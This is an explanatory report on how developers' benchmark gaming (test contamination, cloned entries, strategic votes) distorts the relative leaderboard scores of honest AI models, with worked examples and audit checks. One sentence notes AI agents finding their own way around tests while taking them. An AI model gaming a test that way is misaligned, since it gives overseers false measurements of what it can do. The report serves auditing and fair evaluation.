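# How Gaming by Some AI Models Distorts the Relative Benchmark Scores of Others

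## Relative scores and how one cheat can harm an honest model

Developers, buyers and regulators judge AI models largely by benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. On some benchmarks, a model's score depends only on its own answers, but on others it also depends on how other models did, because the evaluator reports a win rate, a ranking based on votes, a distance from the average or a gain over an earlier model. When one developer illegitimately raises a model's score on a benchmark of this second kind, the scores of models whose developers did nothing wrong can change too. School systems had the same problem when they began to rate teachers by their pupils' test results.

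An *entrant* is whatever the evaluator scores, whether a model or a teacher. An *honest entrant* is one that got its own result without breaking the rules or the spirit of the test.

### Absolute and relative scores

An absolute score depends only on the entrant's own answers and a fixed standard. In a driving theory test, for example, a candidate who gets enough questions right passes, however everyone else does. Many AI benchmarks work the same way. In 2025, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) tested how models handle long documents by asking each one 100 multiple-choice questions about the plots of English novels. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 97 right, and would have got the same score if no other model had been tested.

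A relative score depends on how other entrants did. Testing specialists call such scores norm-referenced, and most people know them from grading on a curve. If the top tenth of the class gets an A, the same paper can earn an A one year and a B the next. The best-known AI example is Arena (earlier Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into one strength score per AI model. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered the main table in third place with 1513 points, pushing Meta's Muse Wonder, with 1511, down to fourth. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because adding 200 to every model's score would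 not change the votes the method predicts.

The distinction between absolute and relative scores is a little less clear than this suggests, because any leaderboard ranks its entrants, and a rank is always relative even when the scores are absolute.

### Why evaluators compare models with each other

Relative scores are used despite this weakness partly because different tasks have different metrics. Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a software framework now in maintenance mode, runs many tasks on many models, and someone then has to combine the results into one number. The HELM Lite leaderboard mixed school science questions, competition mathematics, legal reasoning and translation. It scored some tasks by the share of answers that matched the key exactly, and translation by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. Liang, Mai and colleagues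 (2023), in *HELM Lite*, called averaging such different metrics "dubious semantically". They instead reported the mean win rate, which is the share of other models a model beats on each task, averaged over tasks. Win rates can be averaged this way because they are in the same unit whatever metric a task uses.

They also acknowledged that nobody can interpret a mean win rate without knowing which models were in the comparison. By 2025 Stanford CRFM had decided that this drawback was too serious, at least for its HELM Capabilities leaderboard, and switched to averaging absolute scores.

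Other tasks have no answer key. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) says pairwise voting spread because the quality of open-ended writing is subjective and a single absolute metric captures it badly. A reader who can't decide whether a cover letter deserves 71 or 78 can usually tell which of two letters is better.

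Relative scores also help when a test's difficulty keeps changing. Arena's users bring new questions every day, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) counts as one of Arena's strengths because the test can keep up with the models. But this month's questions may be harder than last month's, so raw success rates would mix the difficulty of the questions with the ability of the models. Comparing models on the same questions cancels out the difficulty.

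In 2025, Stanford CRFM used the answers of 183 models to estimate the difficulty of more than 78,000 questions separately. Scores based on these estimates still depend partly on other models, though. If many of the 183 had seen a question during training, it would look easier than it is, and a later model would get too little credit for answering it.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming means raising a score without a matching rise in the ability that the test should measure. Its main forms are these:

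- A developer trains the model on the test items themselves, so that it recalls answers instead of working them out.
- A developer tunes the model to the test's format or marking scheme, for instance with practice material written in the same style, without touching the items.
- A developer enters many variants of a model and publishes only the best result.
- Someone casts dishonest votes, or organises others to cast them, on a leaderboard that runs on votes.

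All four have a basis in the record or in experiments. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) lists test items in training data among the reasons the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was short-lived. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that tuning to the format is hard to detect and that benchmark rules often don't forbid it.

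On the third form, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest-scoring variant inflates the score even when all the variants are equally good, because every measured score contains some luck and the winner is usually a lucky one. With 27 equally able variants and normally distributed error, the best score would on average be about two standard errors above the true one. Real variants differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine, and how much this practice distorted Arena's table remains in dispute. Separately, Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that reversing three well-chosen votes in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the top model.

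This report defines gaming by its effect, regardless of motive. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) defines it by purpose, as strategic action to improve one model's position. That suits a study of how much effort rigging takes, but it fits less well here, because an honest rival loses just as much when test items slip into another model's training data by accident. The gaming also doesn't have to come from the developer. AI agents sometimes find their own way around a test while taking it, and *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026), a podcast episode, covers several recent cases. Chen and colleagues would object to calling much of this "cheating", because developers are responding to the rewards that benchmarks set up.

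### Three harms to honest entrants

Suppose four models take a test and score 60, 62, 64 and 66. The evaluator reports how far each score is from the average, which is 63. The developer of the top model then games the test to raise the model's score to 90, and the average rises to 69.

| Model | Score before | Distance from average before | Score after | Distance from average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
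| A | 60 | −3 | 60 | −9 |
| B | 62 | −1 | 62 | −7 |
| C | 64 | +1 | 64 | −5 |
| D (games) | 66 | +3 | 90 | +21 |

Model C gave the same answers as before, still scores 64 and is still second. But it has gone from one point above the average to five below, so a buyer who shortlists only above-average models will now drop it. This is **distortion**, which occurs when one entrant's gaming changes an honest entrant's relative score or its order against another honest entrant. Here, D was already first, so an auditor who compared only the order of the models before and after would miss the distortion.

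The effect shrinks as the number of models grows. D's 24 unearned points raise the average of the four models by 6 points, but they would raise the average of 100 models by only 0.24. The effect also depends on the baseline the evaluator uses. The median of the four scores is 63 with or without D's unearned points, so C's distance from the median would not have changed.

Here every honest model lost the same six points, so their order among themselves did not change. Under a mean win rate, gaming can change that order too. Suppose we keep the honest scores and add a second test, in which B comes second and C third. B beats one of its three rivals on the first test and two on the second, while C beats two on the first and one on the second, so both have a mean win rate of one half. Now suppose the developer of A, rather than D, games the first test and raises A's score slightly, from 60 to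 63. A passes B but not C. B's mean win rate falls to one third while C's stays at one half, so C now ranks above B, although neither model's answers have changed. Gordienko and colleagues build this mechanism into their analysis, where the rival's score on the task stays the same but its win rate falls because the gamed model has moved above it.

Something similar happens with real votes. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated adding copies of existing models to a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. Ten copies of one well-chosen model, with the same results as the original, lifted another model from 19th place to 4th, even though neither that model nor the ones it overtook had changed their answers. That was the extreme case, and gains of one to seven places were more typical.

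A simpler harm is **displacement**, in which an honest model drops in rank because a gamed one is placed above it, though its own score does not change. If A had raised its score from 60 to 90 by gaming, B, C and D would each have dropped one place with their absolute scores unchanged. (Muse Wonder's loss of third place looks the same in the rankings, but it is not unfair if the newcomer earned its position.) Chen and colleagues define a developer's payoff as the reward for its rank minus the cost of the extra effort it spends on the benchmark. Because rewards are tied to ranks, any reward a gamed model gains by climbing is lost by the models it passes. If only first place is rewarded, D loses its entire reward and B and C lose nothing.

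They also prove that current benchmarks generally allow no stable outcome, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one would gain by changing its choice. If their model is roughly right, honest developers can't expect the pressure to die down by itself.

These two harms need different repairs. Where the scores are absolute, removing A from the table undoes displacement, because every model below A moves back up. Distortion changes the honest models' own scores, so repairing it requires recalculating them.

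**Baseline inflation** is gaming that raises the starting score from which a later entrant's gain is measured. Suppose a new team builds an honest successor to D that scores 72. That is a gain of 6 points over D's true score of 66, but it looks like a loss of 18 against D's inflated score of 90. This harms the successor even if it never appears on the same leaderboard as the gamed model.

### Why teachers are a useful comparison

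Many American school districts have rated teachers partly by value-added scores, which measure how far pupils score above or below a prediction based on their earlier results. The prediction also depends on how other teachers' pupils did, so the rating is relative. In some districts it has affected pay, tenure and dismissal. Few AI leaderboards have such direct consequences for the people whose models they score.

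Schools also have proven cases of cheating, which AI evaluation mostly lacks. In 2015 a jury in Atlanta convicted eleven former educators of racketeering in a case about altered answers on Georgia's state tests. The evidence against AI models is usually indirect. Gordienko and colleagues note that it is hard to verify how contaminated any given benchmark is, because the developers of the leading closed models don't disclose their training data. Teachers in New York, Texas and elsewhere have also gone to court over their ratings, so judges have had to consider what a person with a bad score may demand to see and challenge. Nothing comparable exists yet for a developer who believes that someone else's gaming lowered its model's rank.

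The comparison between teachers and models has a fairly big weakness. Pupils pass from one teacher to the next, so if a fourth-grade teacher changes wrong answers to right ones, the fifth-grade teacher inherits a class with inflated starting scores and looks like a failure a year later. Models mostly don't inherit each other's scores, because each one is tested separately. The exceptions are evaluations that report a gain over an earlier model, and perhaps models that a developer builds on top of someone else's contaminated model.

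A state, however, may have tens of thousands of teachers, so one cheat barely moves the average against which the others are rated. An AI leaderboard may have a few dozen entrants, or only four. The school evidence should therefore apply best to baseline inflation, and it probably understates how much a single gamed entrant can shift a field average or a win rate.

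## Checking whether a score depends on the other entrants

Before anyone has cheated, an auditor can check whether one entrant's gaming could change another's score, because that depends on how the evaluator computes the scores. The auditor reads the scoring formula, then recomputes the scores with one entrant left out and again with one entrant's task results inflated. Recomputing requires the scoring code and every entrant's result on every task. If the evaluator publishes only final scores, an outsider can do no more than read the formula.

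### Reading the formula

An evaluator can check whether a score depends on the other entrants by asking whether the formula would still work if only one model had ever taken the test. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) ranks models by their mean score over seven Arabic-language benchmarks, and that mean can be computed for a single model. A percentile requires other entrants' results, as does a score "out of 100" when 100 stands for the best model's result, even though that score looks absolute.

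A score can also depend on other entrants through the grading, before the final averaging step. On HELM Capabilities, Stanford CRFM had three language models grade the answers to WildBench, a test of dialogue, and at least two of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) also appeared in the ranking. Deleting a grader's row from the table doesn't remove its grades from the other models' scores, so recomputing the table can't reveal this kind of dependence. Stanford CRFM averaged several models' grades partly because a grader may favour models similar to itself.

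The choice of tests can also depend on the other entrants. Stanford CRFM chose its tests partly by whether leading models already scored close to the maximum on them. If some of those models did so by gaming, a test may seem too easy to be useful when it isn't. Leaving it out then means that the benchmark doesn't count the performance of models that didn't game it.

### Leaving one entrant out and inflating one

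Before changing anything, the auditor should reproduce the published table from the original data. If the scoring method uses random sampling, it makes sense to run the unchanged data twice to see how much the scores vary by chance.

In the leave-one-out test, the auditor deletes one entrant, recalculates the others' scores, then restores that entrant and repeats the process for the next. HELM Capabilities started with 22 models, so testing them all would take 22 recalculations. After each one, the auditor checks whether any remaining entrant's score or the order of any remaining pair has changed. The auditor doesn't compare rank numbers, because everyone below a deleted entrant moves up one place under any scoring rule.

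The inflation test keeps all the entrants and raises one entrant's scores on one or more tasks. The worst case is the simplest place to start. In their study of rigging, Gordienko and colleagues gave the cheating model a perfect score on every task it had trained on. If no other entrant's score changes, whichever entrant and tasks the auditor picks, the calculation doesn't depend on the other entrants. If some scores change, the auditor can repeat the test with smaller gains. Perfect scores overstate the usual case, since leaked test items may raise a result only partly and can even lower results on other tasks.

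Both tests are necessary because removing an entrant can affect the other scores differently from making it honest. In the earlier example with four models, C was one point above the average when D was honest. Removing D puts C two points above the average, higher than at any point in that example.

### A reversal on five tasks

Leave-one-out can also miss a reversal. Suppose three models, A, B and G, take five tasks and the evaluator ranks them by mean win rate. Each model is compared with the other two on every task, which makes 10 comparisons per model.

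| | Order before | Order after G trains on tasks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks 1 and 2 | A, G, B | G, A, B |
| Tasks 3 and 4 | B, A, G | B, A, G |
| Task 5 | G, B, A | G, B, A |
| Comparisons won | A 6, B 5, G 4 | G 6, B 5, A 4 |

At first A wins two comparisons on each of tasks 1 and 2 and one on each of tasks 3 and 4, for a total of 6. Then G trains on tasks 1 and 2 and comes first on both, which takes one win from A on each. B loses no wins because G was already ahead of it on those tasks. A's win rate falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while B's stays at 0.5, so A ends up below B although neither model changed an answer. Under this rule, a model that cheats lowers the scores of only the models it newly overtakes.

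Suppose an auditor has only the table on the right, suspects G and deletes it. B still ranks ahead of A, because it beats A on tasks 3, 4 and 5 and loses only on tasks 1 and 2. A's win rate also stays at 40%, going from 4 wins out of 10 to 2 out of 5. The auditor would wrongly conclude that G had done A no harm. Replacing G's scores on tasks 1 and 2 with lower, plausibly honest ones would reveal the harm. This is the reverse of the inflation test.

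B beats A on three of the five tasks even before the gaming, so there is a fair argument that B deserved to be ahead all along. That argument supports a different rule, pairwise majority, which ranks one model above another if it does better on more of the tasks. Gordienko and colleagues point out that under this rule the order of any two models can't depend on a third. But majorities can form a cycle, as they do here. Before the gaming, A beats G on four tasks, G beats B on three and B beats A on three, so no ranking agrees with all three results.

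Such circles are easy to find in real data. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for them in HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, treating measures such as accuracy and running time as the voters. They found at least one circle in 51 of the subjects. (They searched many combinations of three measures, so this doesn't mean that a typical combination produces one.)

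### Irrelevant models in real rankings

The general point comes from voting theory. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, brought it to AI leaderboards by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. They call a benchmark *ordinal* if it uses only the models' order on each task, and *cardinal* if it averages the scores themselves. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow had proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. For an ordinal benchmark, the conditions are these:

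- No single task dictates the final order.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- The method works for every possible pattern of results.
- The order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.

The last condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is the one that mean win rate breaks.

Zhang and Hardt show this with nine tasks. On four of them the order is 1, 2, 3, on three it is 2, 3, 1, and on two it is 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 are tied, with 10 wins each. Then a fourth model enters. It comes third on the first four tasks, second on the next three and last on the final two, and it never changes the order of the original three. Yet model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, because the newcomer finished behind model 2 on all nine tasks and behind model 1 on only six. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, but its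 rankings give 16, and the order is the same either way.)

They also tried it on HELM's accuracy results. They ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then added the other four fifths and ranked them all together. The order within the top fifth changed, although the added models were all weaker overall.

Gordienko and colleagues found the same effect when they added a single model. For each MMLU subject, they took the 15 most accurate models with complete data and ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, running time and answer length. In 44 of the 57 subjects, they found a model whose addition reversed the order of two existing models. In high school world history, the added model was a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude dropped a place on running time and GPT-3.5 did not. Claude 3 Opus fell from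 third overall to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

That share is probably higher than a leaderboard based on accuracy alone would show, because accurate models are often slow. Disagreement of this kind seems to make rankings fragile. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks disagreed about the models, the more the final ranking moved under irrelevant changes. When models are ranked by win rate, a third entrant can reverse the order of two models only if each beats the other on some tasks. If A beats B on every task, A also beats every model that B beats, so A stays ahead. An auditor who is short of time can therefore begin with the pairs in which each model wins some tasks.

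The researchers added whole models and left existing scores alone, so none of these experiments involved cheating. But a gamed score works through the same mechanism, because it also changes where a third model stands relative to two others.

The cardinal benchmarks in the study were unstable because of a weakness of averages that has nothing to do with the other entrants. Zhang and Hardt mixed random labels into some tasks, which shrinks the gaps between models on those tasks and so reduces the tasks' weight in the average.

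*BenchBench* (2024), from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is a Python package based on this research. It measures how much a benchmark's ranking changes when someone adds weak models or alters the metric in a way that shouldn't matter. An auditor could start with it, but would probably have to add the inflated scores by hand because the package is built around irrelevant changes.

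### Why HELM Capabilities gave up the win rate

When Stanford CRFM introduced HELM Capabilities in March 2025, it switched from mean win rates to mean scores because a model's mean win rate depends on the other models and because small differences in task scores can reverse ranks.

Because win rates are sensitive to small score differences, their dependence on other models is a bigger problem when someone cheats. With 22 models, being overtaken by one rival on one task lowers a model's win rate on that task by 1/21, whether the rival gained a tenth of a point or 30 points. Models near the top are often close together. In the first HELM Capabilities table, Gemini 2.0 Flash led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.679 to 0.674, and two other models shared a score of 0.609. When task scores are this close, a gamed model needs very few unearned points to overtake an honest one.

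Stanford CRFM avoided the old problem of mixed units by choosing metrics that already run from 0 to 1 for four of the five tasks and rescaling the fifth, WildBench, from its range of 1 to 10. The ends of that range are fixed, so a model's rescaled score doesn't depend on the other models. If Stanford CRFM had given 1 to the best model and 0 to the worst, scores would have depended on the other models again, and most of the benefit of the change would have been lost.

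The mean score therefore passes the inflation test, apart from the graders mentioned above. Raising one model's results can cause displacement but not distortion. This doesn't settle which rule is better overall, because a developer usually has to rig fewer tasks to top an average than to top a win-rate table.

### Ranks, scaling and pass marks

Replacing win rates with average ranks doesn't make a score independent of the other entrants. The Borda count, which gives a model points for its position on each task, produces the same order as mean win rate when there are no ties. Gordienko and colleagues note that MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into lists of numbers, uses the Borda count. Percentiles also depend on the other entrants. In a field of 50, a model drops about two percentile points for each rival that passes it.

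Scaling by the field is harder to spot because the results look like ordinary scores. Subtracting the field's average leaves the honest models in the same order, as in the earlier example, but only if all of them took the task. A model that skipped it avoids the drop in score and may pass one that took it. Many evaluators also divide by the spread of the scores to make tasks comparable. One inflated outlier widens the spread, so the differences between honest models on that task shrink and count for less in the total.

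Dividing each score by the best score on its task can reverse the ranking of two honest models, even with very little data. Suppose A scores 50 and B scores 40 on one task, where A has the best score. On another task, A scores 48, B scores 60, and a third model, G, leads with 80.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 50/50 = 1.00 | 48/80 = 0.60 | 0.80 |
| B, before | 40/50 = 0.80 | 60/80 = 0.75 | 0.775 |
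| A, after G scores 100 on task 1 | 50/100 = 0.50 | 48/80 = 0.60 | 0.55 |
| B, after G scores 100 on task 1 | 40/100 = 0.40 | 60/80 = 0.75 | 0.575 |

G's gaming halves the value of every honestly earned point on task 1. A did better than B on that task, so B moves ahead. The plain averages, 49 for A and 50 for B, don't change.

When a pass mark is calculated from the entrants' scores, a small shift in those scores can change whether a model passes. In the earlier example with four models, D's gaming left the median at 63, so C would pass a median pass mark with 64. But if the bottom model raises its score from 60 to 90 by gaming, the median becomes 65 and C fails. An auditor who inflates only the leader's scores would miss this, so the inflation test should also include entrants from the lower half.

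### Difficulty estimated from the entrants' own results

Averaging scores requires running every model on the same tests, which rarely happens over several years because old tests become too easy and nobody runs old models on the new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI addresses this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale by comparing their difficulty wherever the same models were run on several of them.

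The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, in which *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises with capability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21.

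Epoch AI's current method fits capability, difficulty and slope together in a Bayesian model using only the models' scores, so difficulty isn't measured separately. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models can't score highly on it, and a model counts as capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also puts capabilities and difficulties on a single scale. An inflated score can therefore make a benchmark look easier than it is, so honest success on that benchmark counts for less.

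Suppose, for example, that both slopes are 1. Model A took only benchmark X and scored 50%, and model B took only benchmark Y and scored 50%. Model G took both and honestly scored 50% on each. The two benchmarks look equally hard, so A and B come out equally capable. Now suppose G trains on X and scores 90% there. The formula gives G a single capability, so it can fit 90% on X and 50% on Y only by making X easier than Y by the natural logarithm of 9, or about 2.2 units. Because A earned its 50% on X, which now looks easier, A drops 2.2 units below B, and the formula would predict a score of just 10% for A on Y. G gains nothing on B, because the fit attributes G's entire increase on X to the benchmark being easier.

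The error shrinks as more models link the two tests. If nine honest models had also taken both, a simple least-squares fit would reduce the error to a tenth of its size, and the formula would predict about 45% for A on Y. On the ECI's scale, the remaining error would be roughly one point if both benchmarks were as steep as ARC-AGI and nearly three if they were as shallow as WeirdML. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%, so no model's place depends on a single test the way A's does here. The real index should be much more robust than the example, though probably less so for recently released benchmarks that only a few models have taken.

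The effect of gaming on the order of honest models depends heavily on whether the table has missing scores. If every model takes the same tests and all the slopes are equal, making a test look easier lowers every honest model's score by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Stanford CRFM reported in June 2025 that the Rasch model, the version of item response theory with equal slopes, ranked models exactly as their average scores did on the same questions. With a complete table, the Rasch model is therefore no more likely than an average to let gaming change the order of honest models.

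Stanford CRFM's adaptive testing saves money by picking different questions for each model. It relies on question difficulties already estimated from 183 earlier models. A new model that cheats can't change those estimates, so the models to audit are the 183 earlier ones.

Gaming can also affect other models' scores through the fitted slopes, even when every model has a score on every benchmark. Suppose a weak model trains on a hard benchmark and scores 90%, which only the strongest models had managed before. Scores on that benchmark now track capability less closely, so the fit will tend to flatten the slope or treat the results as noisier (Epoch AI estimates both for each benchmark). Either way, a good result there should raise the estimate less for a strong model that didn't train on it.

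The ECI's scale could also mislead an auditor, because inflating one model's results can change another model's published score while leaving its own the same. After fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150. Suppose that before this step the two were at 0 and 2 and another model was at 1, which puts the other model at 140. If an auditor inflated GPT-5's results so that it rose to 2.5, GPT-5 would still be listed at 150, but the other model would drop to 138. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the models.

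Anyone can run these checks on the ECI, because Epoch AI publishes the code. Each score comes with a 90% interval, but the interval can't replace the checks. It is calculated as if the benchmark results were genuine, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a developer trained on the test.

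## What gaming does to leaderboards built on pairwise votes

The Bradley-Terry model, which Arena uses to turn votes into scores, has almost the same formula as the ECI. It differs mainly in comparing a model's strength with another model's strength instead of a benchmark's difficulty. Each model's score therefore depends on how its opponents did, so an opponent that games the leaderboard can reverse the ranking of two models that don't, even if no voter has changed their mind about either of them.

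### From votes to scores

Each model *i* gets a single number, its strength θᵢ. The chance that a voter prefers *i*'s answer to *j*'s depends only on the gap between the two strengths:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two equally strong models each win half the votes. If their scores differ by 1, the stronger model wins about 73%, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Arena converts these scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Leads at the top of the table are much smaller. In the week to 6 September 2026, according to IT之家, Claude Fable 5 led the text table with 1507 points and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505. With a two-point lead, Fable should win about 50.3% of the votes between them.

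The evaluator estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the actual votes as probable as possible. With those values, the number of wins the formula predicts for each model equals the number it really won. If every pair of models has the same number of votes, ranking by strength is therefore the same as ranking by total wins, because a stronger model has a better predicted result against every opponent and so a higher predicted total. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Arena's method that counts a tie as half a win for each side.

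Ranking by total wins is in effect the Borda count, so Fleisig and colleagues expected vote leaderboards to share its weaknesses and looked for them.

Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so the evaluator has to choose a zero point. Huang and colleagues report that Arena did this by fixing the score of one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions another option, making all the strengths add up to zero.

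The method a leaderboard uses to set its scale doesn't affect the order of the models, but it can change how gaming affects their listed scores. Suppose one of three models gains 90 points relative to the other two by gaming. If the leaderboard uses an honest model as the anchor, holding its score fixed, both honest scores stay the same. If the scores must add up to a constant, each honest model loses 30 points. If the gamed model is the anchor, its listed score stays the same and each honest model loses 90 points. An auditor should look at the gap between the honest models, which is the same in all three cases.

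### A reversal with 100 votes per pair

Gaming can also change the gaps. Suppose that A and B are honest, G is not, and each pair of models collects 100 votes.

| | Before G's gaming | After G's gaming |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 48–52 | 48–52 |
| A against G | 70–30 | 40–60 |
| B against G | 60–40 | 40–60 |
| Total wins | A 118, B 112, G 70 | G 120, B 92, A 88 |

At first A leads B by 118 wins to 112. B wins their direct contest 52–48, but A beats G 70–30, while B beats G only 60–40. G then games the leaderboard and beats both models 60–40. A loses 30 wins and B loses 20, so B now leads by 92 to 88, although no vote between A and B has changed. On the Elo scale, A goes from about 14 points ahead of B to about 9 behind.

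A reasonable person could rank either A or B higher, because B won more of the direct votes between them, while A had the better record against the whole field. The problem is that G's gaming determines which one ranks higher.

The order would still flip with 10,000 votes per pair and the same percentages, even though every margin in the table would then be far beyond chance. The reversal is therefore not caused by the small number of votes, which makes 52–48 hardly distinguishable from a coin toss. As in the five-task example, the leave-one-out test would miss the reversal, because B still leads A by 52 to 48 after G is removed.

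### When the honest order survives

Gaming doesn't change the order of the honest models if the Bradley-Terry formula describes the voters correctly, votes are plentiful and gaming multiplies G's odds of winning by the same factor against every opponent. Suppose A beats B by 3 to 2 and B beats G by 3 to 2. Under the formula, A then beats G by 9 to 4. If gaming triples G's odds against both, A's odds against G fall to 3 to 4 and B's to 1 to 2. A's odds are still one and a half times B's, so raising G's strength alone accounts for all the new votes, and the gap between A and B stays the same.

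In the 100-vote example, G's odds rose by a factor of 3.5 against A but only 2.25 against B. Gaming probably produces uneven gains in most cases. A model tuned to write long, cheerful, heavily formatted answers will presumably take more votes from a terse rival than from one that already writes that way.

Even when the gains are equal, the pooled votes may fit no single set of strengths, because voters have different tastes. The formula gives each model one strength for everybody, but programmers may prefer A while people who want help with a letter prefer B. The first column of the table is an example of votes that don't fit, because under the formula a model that loses to B can't also do better than B against G. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) make the same reservation in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, published by Arena, writing that the fitted score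 converges to the true one "when such a θ∗ exists".

When the votes don't fit, equal gains by G against both rivals can still reverse the order of A and B, but the gains must be larger. If G's odds in the first column rose by a factor of 2.25 against both rivals, A would stay ahead. If they rose twentyfold, G would beat A by about 90–10 and B by about 93–7, and B would lead A by 59 wins to 58. Once G beats both heavily, the order of A and B depends mostly on their direct contest.

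When votes are few, chance can produce the same misfit even if all voters have the same taste. If A and B were equally good and each truly beat G 65% of the time, 100 votes per pair could easily produce results like those in the first column. That number is realistic, since Hays and colleagues put the usual count on Arena at tens to hundreds of votes per pair.

The number of votes collected against G determines how much weight its results carry. Suppose A and B still have 100 votes between them, but each has only 10 votes against G. Before the gaming, A has 48 + 7 = 55 wins and B has 52 + 6 = 58. Afterwards, A has 52 and B has 56. B leads both times, so G's gaming no longer changes the order. A gamed model that the evaluator shows constantly can therefore distort the ranking much more than one that voters seldom see. If the formula fitted the voters' choices perfectly, the pairings would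 affect only the precision of the scores.

### What clones do

A clone is a copy or near-copy of a model that a developer enters as a separate competitor. Entering one may count as gaming even if the rules allow it.

Hays and colleagues isolate the role of luck by assuming that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula requires. Each clone collects its own votes, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. They call this the "lottery ticket" effect. In their simplest case, the models are equally good and come from different developers. With ten such models, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies instead of one, there are fourteen entrants, and that developer's chance rises to 5 in 14, or 36%. The copies displace the other nine models, whose chances each fall to 1 in 14, or 7%.

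A clone also changes the other models' scores, because every model is now compared with it. Most models lose to a strong clone and gain extra wins against a weak one. Hays and colleagues prove that this "new competitor" effect can change any model's chance of coming first by at most a constant divided by √*s*, where *s* is the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves the limit.

The proof is only partly reassuring. It gives no value for the constant, so an auditor can't use it to calculate the effect on a particular table. It also covers only the chance of first place, while a buyer may care about the order of the models in sixth and seventh. Most importantly, it assumes that all voters have the same taste. Extra votes don't remove the problem when tastes differ, as the 100-vote example with 10,000 votes per pair illustrates.

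The lottery effect is the larger of the two under their assumptions. They prove that, with enough models and votes, another copy pays off for any developer whose model has a real but uncertain chance of winning. They then simulated votes from Arena's published scores of 1 January 2026, treating those scores as the truth and giving each pair the average number of votes for its table. Some models rose by seven places or more with a single clone. The gains were larger on tables such as coding, where a pair had 30 votes or fewer. Small amounts of luck go a long way on Arena because the models are so close together: at the time, the first-placed model was expected to beat the twentieth only 58% of the time. (Their remedy is to have developers rank their own models in advance.)

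In the simulations by Fleisig and colleagues, each copy has exactly the same results as the original, so luck plays no part. Copies of one model can still raise another model's standing, as the first column of the 100-vote table shows. Without G, B leads A by 4 wins. With G included, A leads by 6, because A wins 70 votes against G and B wins only 60. Each further copy of G would add 10 wins to A's lead.

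The largest gain a model could get from ten copies averaged only 2.7 places. Models just below a cluster of slightly higher scores tended to rise the most, because a few extra points moved them past several rivals. An honest model in such a cluster is therefore easier for a gaming model to overtake.

An average model in the data has about 3,600 votes, so ten copies would add about 36,000 to the original 100,000. An evaluator who watches new entries would probably notice. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the data from a quarter of its size to double, manipulating the same share of the votes or models moved the rankings by about as much or slightly more. The number of votes an attack needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the table's size. Arena's main text table has more than five million votes, so an attack on it would need many more than an attack on a small specialist table.

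They also simulated dishonest voting. When strategic votes made up at most a tenth of the data, models rose by up to 20 places, and many of those votes were on pairs that didn't include the favoured model. A false vote for a weak model over a strong one lowers the strong model's score, which can move a third model up. Skewing the mix of questions towards a model's best language moved models by up to 15 places, even though every simulated vote was honest. Combining this skew with copies moved them by up to 45. Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting wins differently, which curbs the most extreme gains from copies.

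### Taking models out of real votes

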